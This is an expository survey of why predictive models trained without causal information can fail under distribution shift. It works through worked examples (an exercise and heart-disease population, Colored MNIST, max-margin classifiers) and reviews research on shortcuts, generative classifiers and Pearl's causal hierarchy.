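# Whether a model can be trusted to generalise when its training data omit the causal structure of the task

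## Background: prediction, causes and changed conditions

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate an outcome that nobody has observed yet. Banks use such models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals to predict whether a patient will fall ill. In machine learning, a computer builds the model by searching past cases for a rule that links the inputs (the recorded facts) to the outcome. The rule reflects which things occurred together in those cases, but not necessarily which caused which, and the cases often lack the information needed to tell. Such a rule may work for years and then fail after a hospital buys new equipment or a government changes a policy. Researchers disagree about what would justify trusting it through such a change.

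People made predictions without knowing causes long before computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley took a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau, worked out how many people were alive at each age, and used the table to price life annuities. Hardt and Recht (2021) tell this story in their machine-learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, to make the point that prediction requires no physics. Halley had no theory of why people in Breslau died when they did, and he didn't need one as long as the people who bought annuities died at the same rates as people in Breslau.

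### What a test score guarantees

The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. An engineer chooses a loss function, which puts a number on how bad each wrong prediction is, and a family of candidate rules, such as all the possible settings of a neural network. Training is then a search for the rule f with the lowest average loss on the n training cases:

R_S[f] = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all n cases

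The user cares about a different quantity, R[f], the expected loss over the whole population that the cases came from. Hardt and Recht relate it to the training loss, R_S[f], with a tautology: R[f] = R_S[f] + (R[f] − R_S[f]). Training reduces R_S[f]. The term in brackets is the generalisation gap, which can be very large for a rule that has only memorised its training cases.

Engineers check for this by holding back some cases and scoring the finished model on them. If the held-back cases are drawn independently from the training distribution (the probabilities with which combinations of inputs and outcomes occur in the training data), and the loss has an upper limit, Hoeffding's inequality applies. With n test cases, the measured score differs from the true one by an amount of order 1/√n, so quadrupling n halves the uncertainty. If engineers score k models on the same test set, and all k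 were fixed beforehand, the largest error among the scores grows only to order √(log k / n). Repeated tuning against one test set weakens the guarantee, because the models are then no longer independent of the test cases.

This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the model works inside. It holds equally for a rule that tracks a disease and a rule that tracks the brand of scanner. Its assumptions are about the cases, mainly that future cases will come from the same distribution as the test cases. A good test score therefore guarantees only low error on further cases from that distribution.

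*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the neural networks that scored higher on held-out data did worse than the others when conditions changed. The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, with a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.92 on held-out pictures with the same watermark pattern. (The score is the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing gives 0.5.) Networks trained with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal scored 0.89 on the same test, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the networks that used the watermark. On pictures where the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs, those networks scored 0.79 and the others 0.89. The first test was still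 an accurate measure of performance on pictures from the same source.

### Seeing and setting

A causal model can describe what would happen if somebody intervened, which frequencies alone cannot do. It consists of a graph and a mechanism for each variable. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A mechanism is a rule that produces a variable's value from the variables that point to it and random noise.

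Hardt and Recht explain the idea with an invented population. Each person exercises with probability 1/2. People who exercise are never overweight and never develop heart disease. People who do not exercise become overweight with probability 1/3 and develop heart disease with probability 1/3, and the two are independent. The graph has three variables and two arrows:

overweight ← exercise → heart disease

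If we see that a person is overweight, we know that they do not exercise, so P(heart disease | overweight) is 1/3, twice the overall rate of 1/6. Now suppose that something outside the system makes everybody overweight, whether or not they exercise. Causal modellers call this an intervention and write it do(overweight). To compute its effect, they delete the arrow into "overweight", fix its value, and leave every other mechanism unchanged. Weight predicts heart disease in this example but does not cause it, and half of the population still exercises, so P(heart disease | do(overweight)) is 1/6, the same as the overall rate.

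Seeing a value and setting it sometimes give the same probability. In a second invented population, where being overweight is the only thing that prompts anyone to exercise, both probabilities are 1/6. Whether they differ depends on the arrows in the causal model, and the records may not be enough to determine those arrows, since two causal models can fit the same data.

The first graph also illustrates the other terms. When the outcome is heart disease, exercise is its causal parent, a variable that directly affects it. Exercise is also a confounder, because it affects both the input (weight) and the outcome, and it is a hidden confounder if nobody recorded it. Weight is then a proxy for exercise, a recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded one. If the model instead has to predict from people's weight whether they exercise, weight is an anti-causal feature, an input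 that is an effect of the outcome. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, point out that machine learning routinely predicts causes from effects. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, and software that reads handwriting infers the intention from the image. Diagnosis likewise infers a disease from the symptoms it causes.

### Kinds of distribution shift

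An environment is a setting that data come from, such as a hospital, a state or a period. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, so the mix of cases is different but the chances of each outcome for a given kind of case are the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, as when a disease becomes more common but presents the same way as before. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs now have different chances of the outcome. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) adds the case where P(Y) stays the same and P(X|Y) changes, for instance because new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different.

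Changing one mechanism at a time in the exercise population produces all of them.

| What changes | Prediction task | Effect on the probabilities | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of people who exercise falls from 1/2 to 1/4 | Heart disease from exercise | P(X) changes; the risk stays at 0 with exercise and 1/3 without | Covariate |
| The same fall in exercise | Exercise from weight | P(Y) changes; the chance of being overweight stays at 0 with exercise and 1/3 without | Label |
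| A drug halves the heart risk of people who do not exercise | Heart disease from exercise | P(X) stays; the risk without exercise falls from 1/3 to 1/6 | Concept |
| Richer food makes 2/3 of people who do not exercise overweight, up from 1/3 | Exercise from weight | P(Y) stays; P(X\|Y) changes | Anti-causal feature |
| The share of people who exercise falls from 1/2 to 1/4 | Heart disease from weight, with exercise unrecorded | P(X), P(Y), P(X\|Y) and P(Y\|X) all change | All at once |

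The fall in exercise appears three times, each time as a different kind of shift. For a model with exercise among its inputs, it is about the mildest kind of change. For a model that has only people's weight, the same fall raises the heart risk of people who are not overweight from 2/15 to 2/9, and nothing in the inputs explains the rise. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) describe the general case in *When Shift Happens*. A change in an unrecorded variable produces covariate shift when the variable acts on the outcome only through the inputs, and label shift when it acts on the inputs only through the outcome. When it acts on both directly, all of these probabilities can change together, and Reddy and colleagues regard this as the usual situation in real data. The joint distribution of inputs and outcome for each value of the unrecorded variable still stays fixed, but a model without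 that variable cannot use it.

Label shift is relatively easy to correct. In the table's example, the chance that a person of normal weight exercises drops from 3/5 to 1/3, so the old predictions are wrong. But P(X|Y) hasn't changed, so Bayes' rule gives the corrected predictions once the new P(Y) is known. This correction doesn't work when P(X|Y) itself changes. Butler and colleagues say that if a shift alters how a disease produces a symptom, the symptom can no longer be used to detect the disease. That seems too strong, because weight still carries plenty of information about exercise after the change in food, even though the old way of inferring exercise from weight no longer holds.

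Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though P(Y|X) stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a rule learned from finite data tends to fit well only where training inputs were common, so it can fail on inputs that become common later. An analyst who assumes covariate shift also makes an implicit assumption about the causal graph. *Semi-Generative Modelling*, a 2018 paper on adapting models to new environments, shows that when the inputs include effects of the outcome, assuming covariate shift requires that the environment does not act directly on those effects.

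The same statistical symptom can have several causes, each needing a different repair. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so the investigators reweight the training cases to match, but this barely helps. The second hospital uses different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead. The mechanism that changed may not concern patients at all. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses "annotation shift" to mean a change in how experts label images, which alters P(Y|X) while patients' anatomy stays the same. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a failed data-processing job that fills a column with blanks.

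### What training data can leave out

Training data can omit the causal structure of a task in three senses. Collecting more of the same data does not fix any of them, so it helps to distinguish them.

Training data may omit a relevant cause. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts who receives food stamps from facts about households. Its data may have no column for each state's eligibility rules.

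The data may instead contain every variable needed but lack the variation that would separate cause from correlation. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a rule that detects cows and a rule that detects green pasture fit the labels equally well. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call such data underspecified.

Finally, past decisions may be built into the outcomes. A hospital's records show how its sickest patients fared with treatment, but not directly how they would have fared without it. Lenders' records have a similar gap, since only people who got a loan can repay one. Hardt and Recht write this as Y = T·Y₁ + (1 − T)·Y₀, where T is 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, Y₁ is the outcome with treatment and Y₀ is the outcome without it. The past decision T determines which of the two outcomes is observed.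 Suppose doctors in the exercise population had given every overweight person a drug that prevents heart disease completely. The recorded risk would be 0 for overweight people and 2/15 for everyone else. A model trained on these records would be accurate as long as the doctors kept to their policy. But a manager who used it to decide who could do without the drug would withdraw it from overweight people, and their risk would return to 1/3.

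### Changed relationships and changed questions

The manager's mistake is different in kind from the watermark failure, though people often confuse the two. In the watermark case, the relationship between inputs and outcome changed while the question (cat or dog?) stayed the same. The manager's question itself changed, from "what will happen?" to "what will happen if we act?"

A model can predict perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers in a region correlate with its birth rate. Stork numbers may predict births well, this year and in later years, but a politician could not raise the birth rate by breeding storks. Hardt and Recht give an example about driving. Counting accidents is enough to find out whether 16-year-olds have more of them than 18-year-olds, but not whether raising the legal driving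 age would reduce deaths, because the older drivers may be safer only because they have had more practice.

When the confounder is on record, ordinary data can still answer a question about acting. The method is to estimate the risk separately at each value z of the confounder and then average over the whole population:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = the sum over z of P(Y | X = x, z) × P(z)

Suppose a pill makes everybody slim and has no other effect. People who exercise still have a risk of 0 and people who do not still have a risk of 1/3, so the average risk stays at 1/6. This calculation requires the exercise column, and a naive reading of the data without it is badly wrong. When an overweight person takes the pill, their inputs to the model change from those of a group with a risk of 1/3 to those of a group with a risk of 2/15, but their actual risk stays at 1/3.

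The pill example also shows how acting on a prediction can create a distribution shift. Once everybody is slim, the heart risk among slim people rises from 2/15 to 1/6, so the old model is wrong even when used only for prediction.

Answers about the effects of acting do not automatically hold when conditions change, either. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give mostly to severe cases, who are also less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, the effect of treatment on a patient of given severity stays the same, but the observed link between treatment and recovery changes. The average effect over all patients also changes, because P(z) in the formula is different. A hospital that relied on the average from a trial with milder cases would be wrong about its own patients, even if the trial had firmly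 established causation.

### Stable and unstable correlations

"Spurious correlation" has two meanings in this literature, which lead to different advice. In statistics, it means any association between an input and an outcome that does not come from the input affecting the outcome. Machine-learning researchers often mean an association that breaks when conditions change. Ye and colleagues use both meanings in one survey. They call features spurious because their correlations tend to shift, then a page later define the term as correlation without causation. The statistical sense is more useful because it leaves open whether a given correlation will last.

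Many inputs predict an outcome without causing it, and these predictions can fail when conditions change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes a drop in air pressure that first lowers the mercury in a barometer and then brings a storm. The mercury has no effect on the weather, but people can rely on it as long as pressure drives both. If someone carries the barometer up a mountain, the reading falls with no storm coming, because altitude now affects the mercury too. The predictions from a single input can also be stable for some people and not others. In the exercise population, no overweight person exercises, so their heart risk stays at 1/3 however many people exercise, while the risk for everyone else changes.

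Causal relationships can break down. Barboza and colleagues mention patients who become resistant to a drug after long use, so that the same dose has less effect even though it did cause their earlier improvement.

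## How training comes to rely on a correlation that later breaks

Empirical risk minimisation gives weight to any feature that lowers the average loss on the training cases, whether or not the feature will still predict the label in later data. Sometimes an unreliable feature is the best predictor in the training data. It is harder to explain the cases where a reliable feature would have predicted every training label by itself, but the trained network uses the unreliable one anyway.

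### When the unreliable feature predicts better

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a test simple enough to work out by hand. It uses MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The researchers labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 25%. The digit's shape therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time, and nothing in the image shows which labels they flipped. They then coloured each image red or green according to its final label, with deliberate errors, so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

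If the two training environments contribute equally, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images. Shape and colour err independently of each other, so we can compare them by their log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) and add these up:

shape: ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

colour: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

When shape and colour point to the same label, their log-odds add up to 2.83, and that label is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, colour outweighs shape by 0.64 in log-odds, and the label it points to is right about 65% of the time. The best possible rule for the training distribution therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, and shape affects only how confident the prediction is. This rule scores 85% in the training environments and 10% in the test environment, while a rule that follows shape scores 75% in both.

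Real networks came close to this. With ordinary training, they scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. No rule can average more than 85% on new images from the training environments, so the networks must also have memorised some of their training images. Networks given the same images in grey scored 73.5% on the training environments and 73.0% on the test environment.

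Colour outweighs shape when its agreement with the label, c, satisfies c / (1 − c) > 0.75 / 0.25, which means c > 0.75. The same threshold applies once the model is in use, because a rule that follows colour is right as often as colour agrees with the label. If the agreement fell from 85% to 78%, the colour rule would become less accurate but still beat the shape rule. The shape rule would be better only if the agreement fell below 75%.

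If more than 2/15 of the training images (about 13%) had come from the test environment, colour would have matched the label in less than 75% of the pool, and the best rule would have followed shape. More images from the original two environments would only have made the estimate of 85% more precise.

### When the reliable feature would have been enough

The Colored MNIST result depends on the flipped labels, which give a rule based on shape alone a 25% error rate. In many real tasks the reliable feature is enough by itself. An animal's shape, for example, is enough to tell a cow from a camel, so also using the background cannot improve accuracy. Yet networks trained mostly on cows on grass and camels on sand still use the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the reason in tasks they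 had made as easy as possible, where a linear rule based on the reliable feature makes no errors and the unreliable feature takes only two values.

The simplest version of the task has four kinds of picture. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A linear classifier computes w × shape + s × background and predicts "cow" if the total is positive. If training goes on long enough, the classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights (the lowest w² + s²) that put every training picture at least 1 on the correct side of zero. A cow on grass scores w + s and a cow on sand scores w − s. For both to be at least 1, w must be at least 1 + |s|, so the smallest weights are w = 1 and s = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the background, however rare cows on sand are. Real classifiers do use the background, so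 the four-picture version must leave something out.

One reason a classifier comes to rely on the background is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. Suppose it scores each animal as w × shape + s × background, where grass is 1, sand is −1, and a positive score means cow. Some cows on grass stand in fog and have a shape value of only 0.2, and some camels on sand have −0.2. The few animals on the "wrong" background are all clearly visible, with shape values of 1 for cows and −1 for camels. Using shape alone, the classifier needs w = 5 to give every animal a margin of at least 1, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. If it also uses the background, w = 5/3 and s = 2/3 are enough, and w² + s² falls from 25 to about 3.2. The max-margin classifier minimises w² + s², so it uses the background. It then gives a foggy cow on sand a score of 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and predicts a camel.

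Something similar happens with real images. When the researchers fitted max-margin classifiers to MNIST digits, larger training sets required larger weights, probably because they contain more hard cases. The minority group (the cases where the correlation fails) is small, so fitting it by shape takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. Let r be the size of the weights for the minority group divided by the size for the whole dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that in their easy tasks, with background values of ±1, the weight on the background lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the fog example r is 1/5, the bounds are 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67. As the correlation approaches 100%, the minority group shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the background then shifts the total by 2, enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of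 1 into a wrong one. As the correlation disappears, r approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches 0.

The other factor, a statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. In the example of the four clear pictures, 90% of the animals are on their usual background. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, starts with weights near zero and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. At the start every picture has about the same loss, so each has about equal influence on the adjustment. Their combined effect is 1 on the shape weight and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the background weight, so in these first steps the classifier learns to use the correlation between animal and background.

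Later training steps reduce the model's reliance on the background extremely slowly. With an exponential loss, the background weight levels off at ½ ln(0.9 / 0.1), about 1.1, while the shape weight keeps growing in proportion to ln t, where t is the training time. The background's share of the prediction eventually goes to zero, but halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues proved the same 1/ln t rate for all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, with a multiplier that grows with the strength of the correlation. The leftover weight is harmless when the animal is clearly visible, but it matters when the shape is indistinct or the background feature is stronger than it was in training.

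Any real dataset is likely to have both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues built one with only the statistical kind. They made two copies of each image, one with the added feature matching the label and one with it reversed, and then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they do not change the max-margin solution. Networks trained on the ten-to-one set still relied on the added feature more than networks trained on the balanced set, on both digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The theorems also show that the problem disappears for linear classifiers on the easy tasks when both skews are absent. Nobody has shown this for deep networks on real tasks, where the researchers expect further causes.

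### The pull towards simple features

In the cow example, a linear rule could use either feature. The problem is worse when the unreliable feature is also the simpler one, as it often is. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. In one experiment they stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Networks trained on 50,000 of these images classified them perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the test images hardly changed the predictions, but shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs were informative too, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

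In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature the worse predictor. It gave the right label 95% of the time with a single cut, while each of the other features was right every time but needed a boundary with six pieces. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. The same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed it. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule is the best rule for the training distribution, but here the networks missed a better rule that they were able to learn. The researchers tried many settings of the training algorithm and none fixed the problem, although they concede that others might.

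In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that learning one feature can keep a network from learning another. The label in their task depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input predicts it alone. A third input matches the label in the majority of cases. In a two-layer network, the weights on the third input grow exponentially almost from the start, while the weights that detect the difference receive a much smaller initial gradient. The network soon classifies the majority cases confidently. Those cases then contribute little to the gradient, so most of the training signal vanishes before the network has learned the real rule. As the minority's share of the data approaches zero, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the real rule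 if the third input were absent.

A network can still learn the real rule if the minority of examples that contradict the shortcut is large enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it reaches ln((1 − λ) / λ), where λ is the minority's share of the data. (For λ = 0.15 this is 1.73, the value for colour in Colored MNIST.) At that point, the minority influences training about as strongly as the rest of the data combined. In simulations with a large enough λ, the networks then learned the real rule and classified both groups correctly, though the shortcut survived in a separate set of neurons. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) likewise attributes recovery in capable models to the minority's growing relative influence once the shortcut is saturated. These results suggest that the number of exceptions matters more than whether a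 shortcut exists, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's evidence for recovery comes from simulations and an idealised calculation.

The training algorithm also affects how strongly a model favours simple features, and this preference isn't always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of cases, with Muon, an algorithm that learns different features at more even rates. Models were trained to recognise digits in images with an added misleading pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it.

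### Hospital notes and online posts

The experiments so far use features that researchers planted in images or invented data. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study text from several real sources, where the label correlates with the document's source. Suppose one hospital contributes notes that were selected because they mention drug abuse. A model can learn to treat an abbreviation peculiar to that hospital as a sign of drug abuse, and it will then overestimate drug abuse once the hospital starts sending ordinary notes. Tan and colleagues call such a change in the link between source and label a provenance shift.

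The researchers used three datasets, made up of clinical notes labelled for drug abuse, hospital notes labelled for whether the patient died, and online posts labelled for hate speech. In each, they sampled the training documents so that positive labels were four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed the ratio for the shifted test. Half of the documents were positive, and half came from each source. Guessing the label from the source alone would therefore be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the shifted test, much as with colour in Colored MNIST. The researchers scored each model by worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group of documents where it does worst.

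With ordinary training, the in-distribution score was high almost from the beginning. The score on shifted data rose slowly or fell as training continued, and it never came near the in-distribution score. Stopping training at the right moment would not have produced a robust model. Tan and colleagues checked the saved version that did best on the shifted data, which nobody could identify before deployment, and even that version was not robust. Across five repeated runs, a higher in-distribution score did not reliably mean a higher score after the shift. The size of the shift predicted the drop in score much better, and the relationship was nearly linear in each dataset.

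The damage varied a lot by task. After the full reversal, ordinary training scored 0.83 on drug abuse, 0.51 on hate speech and 0.37 on mortality. Simply discarding training documents until source and label were unrelated worked best, raising the three scores to 0.87, 0.61 and 0.47 and the average from 0.57 to 0.65. Repeating the scarce documents instead gave an average of 0.64. Fifteen other methods, all more elaborate, averaged between 0.56 and 0.62. Even the improved mortality score of 0.47 is poor for a yes-or-no question, and rebalancing is only possible if somebody recorded where each document came from.

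### Models of the whole input

All the classifiers above are discriminative: they estimate P(Y|X) directly. A generative classifier instead learns what inputs with each label look like, by estimating P(X|Y), and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely label. To model a whole picture of a cow, it has to learn about the cow as well as the grass. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests whether this reduces reliance on shortcuts.

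The researchers built image classifiers from diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, and text classifiers from small language models. They trained all the models from scratch without extra data, including the discriminative ones used for comparison, and chose settings by in-distribution accuracy alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first in-distribution and then after the shift. The second figure is for a new hospital for the tissue slides, the worst region in a later period for the satellite images, and the worst group for the other datasets.

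| Task | Ordinary training | Best of three anti-shortcut methods, after the shift | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land or water bird) | 88.8 → 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 → 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 92.4 → 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 → 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 → 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 → 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 → 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 → 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 → 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 → 61.4 |

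The generative classifiers did best after the shift on all five tasks, though on CelebA they beat a simple rebalancing method by only half a point. On CivilComments they gave up almost eleven points of in-distribution accuracy.

Li and colleagues traced the generative classifier's advantage to the training signal. In the discriminative model for comments, the signal from majority cases soon vanished, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, while in the generative model it stayed about the same throughout training. Model size does not seem to explain the advantage, since the generative text model was smaller than the discriminative one and larger discriminative image models did no better. Training a discriminative text model to predict the words of each comment along with its label didn't help either. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for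 the generative classifier.

Li and colleagues compared a simple generative method with logistic regression, a standard discriminative method, on a small artificial dataset. The data had one reliable feature, one feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. Logistic regression put substantial weight on the unreliable feature until it had thousands of training cases, while the generative method put almost none on it with as few as 16 cases. But when the reliable feature was made four times as noisy, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both before and after the shift.

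Generative classifiers would not solve Colored MNIST. Applying Bayes' rule to a perfect model of P(X|Y) in its training environments gives exactly the log-odds calculated earlier, so the prediction follows colour. Generative classifiers can help when training overlooks a reliable feature that predicts the label well enough, but they cannot detect that the better predictor is about to fail. The diffusion version also takes a lot of computation, because it needs many passes through the network for each possible label.

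### What more data from the same source would change

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to work out which feature a model will rely on at a given amount of data. It treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule takes L bits to write down, plus D bits per training case to correct its imperfect predictions, so the total length for N cases is L + N × D. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to write down and 0.5 bits per case, and a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and 0.1 bits per case. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to N = 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 cases, and the shape rule does after that. In this situation, more data from the same source does end the reliance on colour.

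Still more data can create a new problem. Suppose the model could also learn a rule that memorises the quirks of each training environment, and that this rule takes 5,100 bits to describe and no further bits per case. Beyond 40,000 cases, it needs the fewest bits in total, and it may fail in any new environment. Marty and colleagues found both transitions in networks trained on a variant of Colored MNIST, where some images also had watermarks specific to their environment. When watermarks were present, the networks relied most on digit shape at intermediate amounts of data, then relied on it less as they learned the watermarks. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed transition points had a correlation of 0.976.

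The original Colored MNIST never reaches the first of these transitions. Colour is both simpler and more predictive than shape there, so more data from the same two environments would not make shape the better choice. More data would not help with the stacked digits and photographs either, because every new zero would again appear with a car, and no example would show that the digit is the wrong feature to use. More data would help in the XOR task as long as exceptions remain a fixed and sufficiently large share of it, because training on them can correct the shortcut.

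More data can remove a geometric skew by adding hard cases to the minority group. In the fog example, a single foggy cow on sand would be enough, because the smallest weights that classify it and the rest correctly are w = 5 and s = 0. In practice the majority group gains hard cases too, so the gap may close slowly or not at all. More data from the same source do not change a statistical skew, because it depends on the proportions of the groups, which stay the same. Rebalancing the groups removes it, which may partly explain why Tan and colleagues got better results by discarding documents.

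The source of a correlation determines whether a more careful sample from the same world would help. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, separate correlations that arise from how people collected the data from those that exist in the world. If only the pictures of waterbirds have a photographer's signature in the corner, pictures from other photographers will break the correlation. But waterbirds do spend more time near water, so even in a random sample of the world's birds, photographs of waterbirds away from water, which could correct the model, would still be in the minority.

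## The view that trust requires causal knowledge

If more data from the same source cannot be relied on to correct a model, then on one view only knowledge of what causes what can justify trusting it when conditions change. The view's best-known advocate, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, lists seven tasks that causal modelling has accomplished and that he considers out of reach for systems that learn only associations (Pearl, 2018). The argument starts from the fact that several causal models can fit the same dataset but predict different outcomes after a change.

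### Two models that fit the same data

Let X be the level of a substance in the blood and Y the severity of a disease, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose first that the substance causes the disease, with X standard normal and Y = 0.8X plus independent normal noise of variance 0.36. Now suppose instead that the disease raises the level of the substance, with Y standard normal and X = 0.8Y plus independent normal noise of variance 0.36. In both models, X and Y have variance 1 (0.8² + 0.36 = 1) and a correlation of 0.8. The means, variances and correlation completely determine a joint normal distribution, so X and Y have the same joint distribution under both models. No test score or other quantity computed from such data can therefore distinguish the models, even with unlimited patients.

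The two models make different predictions about interventions. If doctors see a patient with X = 2, the expected severity is 1.6 in both models. If they inject the substance until X = 2, the expected severity is still 1.6 in the first model but 0 in the second, where the substance has no effect on the disease.

The two models also give different predictions after some distribution shifts. Suppose something unrelated to the disease, such as a new diet, raises the variance of X, the level of the substance, from 1 to 4. The best prediction of Y is still 0.8X in the first model, but it becomes 0.2X in the second, because most of the variation in X now has nothing to do with the disease.

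| | Substance causes disease | Disease raises substance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Y on seeing X = 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected Y after setting X to 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Mean squared error of 0.8X before the shift | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Mean squared error of 0.8X after the shift | 0.36 | 2.28 |
| Mean squared error of 0.2X after the shift | 1.80 | 0.84 |

Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1 in the second model, so after the shift the old rule is worse than ignoring the blood test. Unlabelled data from the new environment would not help the engineer choose, because the new distribution of X is the same in both models.

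Other information could settle whether the disease affects the substance or the substance affects the disease. If a vaccine that acts only on the disease also changes the levels of the substance, the disease must affect the substance. If the effect is a curved function of the cause plus independent noise, the engineer can usually infer the direction from ordinary data. But in both cases the engineer has to know or assume something about the mechanisms that the data do not establish.

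### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means observing a variable, doing means setting it, and imagining means considering what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning (ordinary training on labelled cases) in the seeing layer and bandit algorithms, which try out actions and observe the results, in the doing layer.

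Even a perfect experiment can leave questions about imagining open. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover and half die, and the same is true of the patients who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial's results are the same in both cases, but if a patient took the drug and died, the drug is to blame only in the second case.

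According to the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above unanswered for almost all causal models. "Almost all" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the layers of seeing and doing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without added assumptions, the observed distribution never determines the results of every intervention.

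The theorem still allows some causal questions to be answered from ordinary data. In the exercise population, we could calculate the effect of a slimming pill by averaging over the recorded confounder, because we already had the graph. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies the related question of how far one must go beyond observation to tell apart causal models that fit the same observations.

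### Carrying results into a new environment

Predicting what will happen in a new environment requires knowing both the causal graph and which mechanisms differ there. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, a computer scientist who helped prove the hierarchy theorem, developed transportability theory to work out what can be inferred from this knowledge.

To draw a selection diagram, an analyst starts with the causal graph and adds a node, S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between the old environment and the new one. Where there is no arrow, the analyst assumes the mechanism is the same in both. Formal rules then determine which results carry over. For instance, P(Y|X) carries over if, once we know X, also knowing which environment a case came from would not help us predict Y.

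In the blood example, the new diet affects X, so the diagram has an arrow from S to X. If the substance causes the disease, the diagram is S → X → Y. A patient's level then determines their risk, whatever produced it, so P(Y|X) carries over to the new environment. If the disease raises the substance, the diagram is S → X ← Y. P(Y|X) then does not carry over, because a high level may come from the disease or from the diet, and the probability of disease at a given level depends on the environment.

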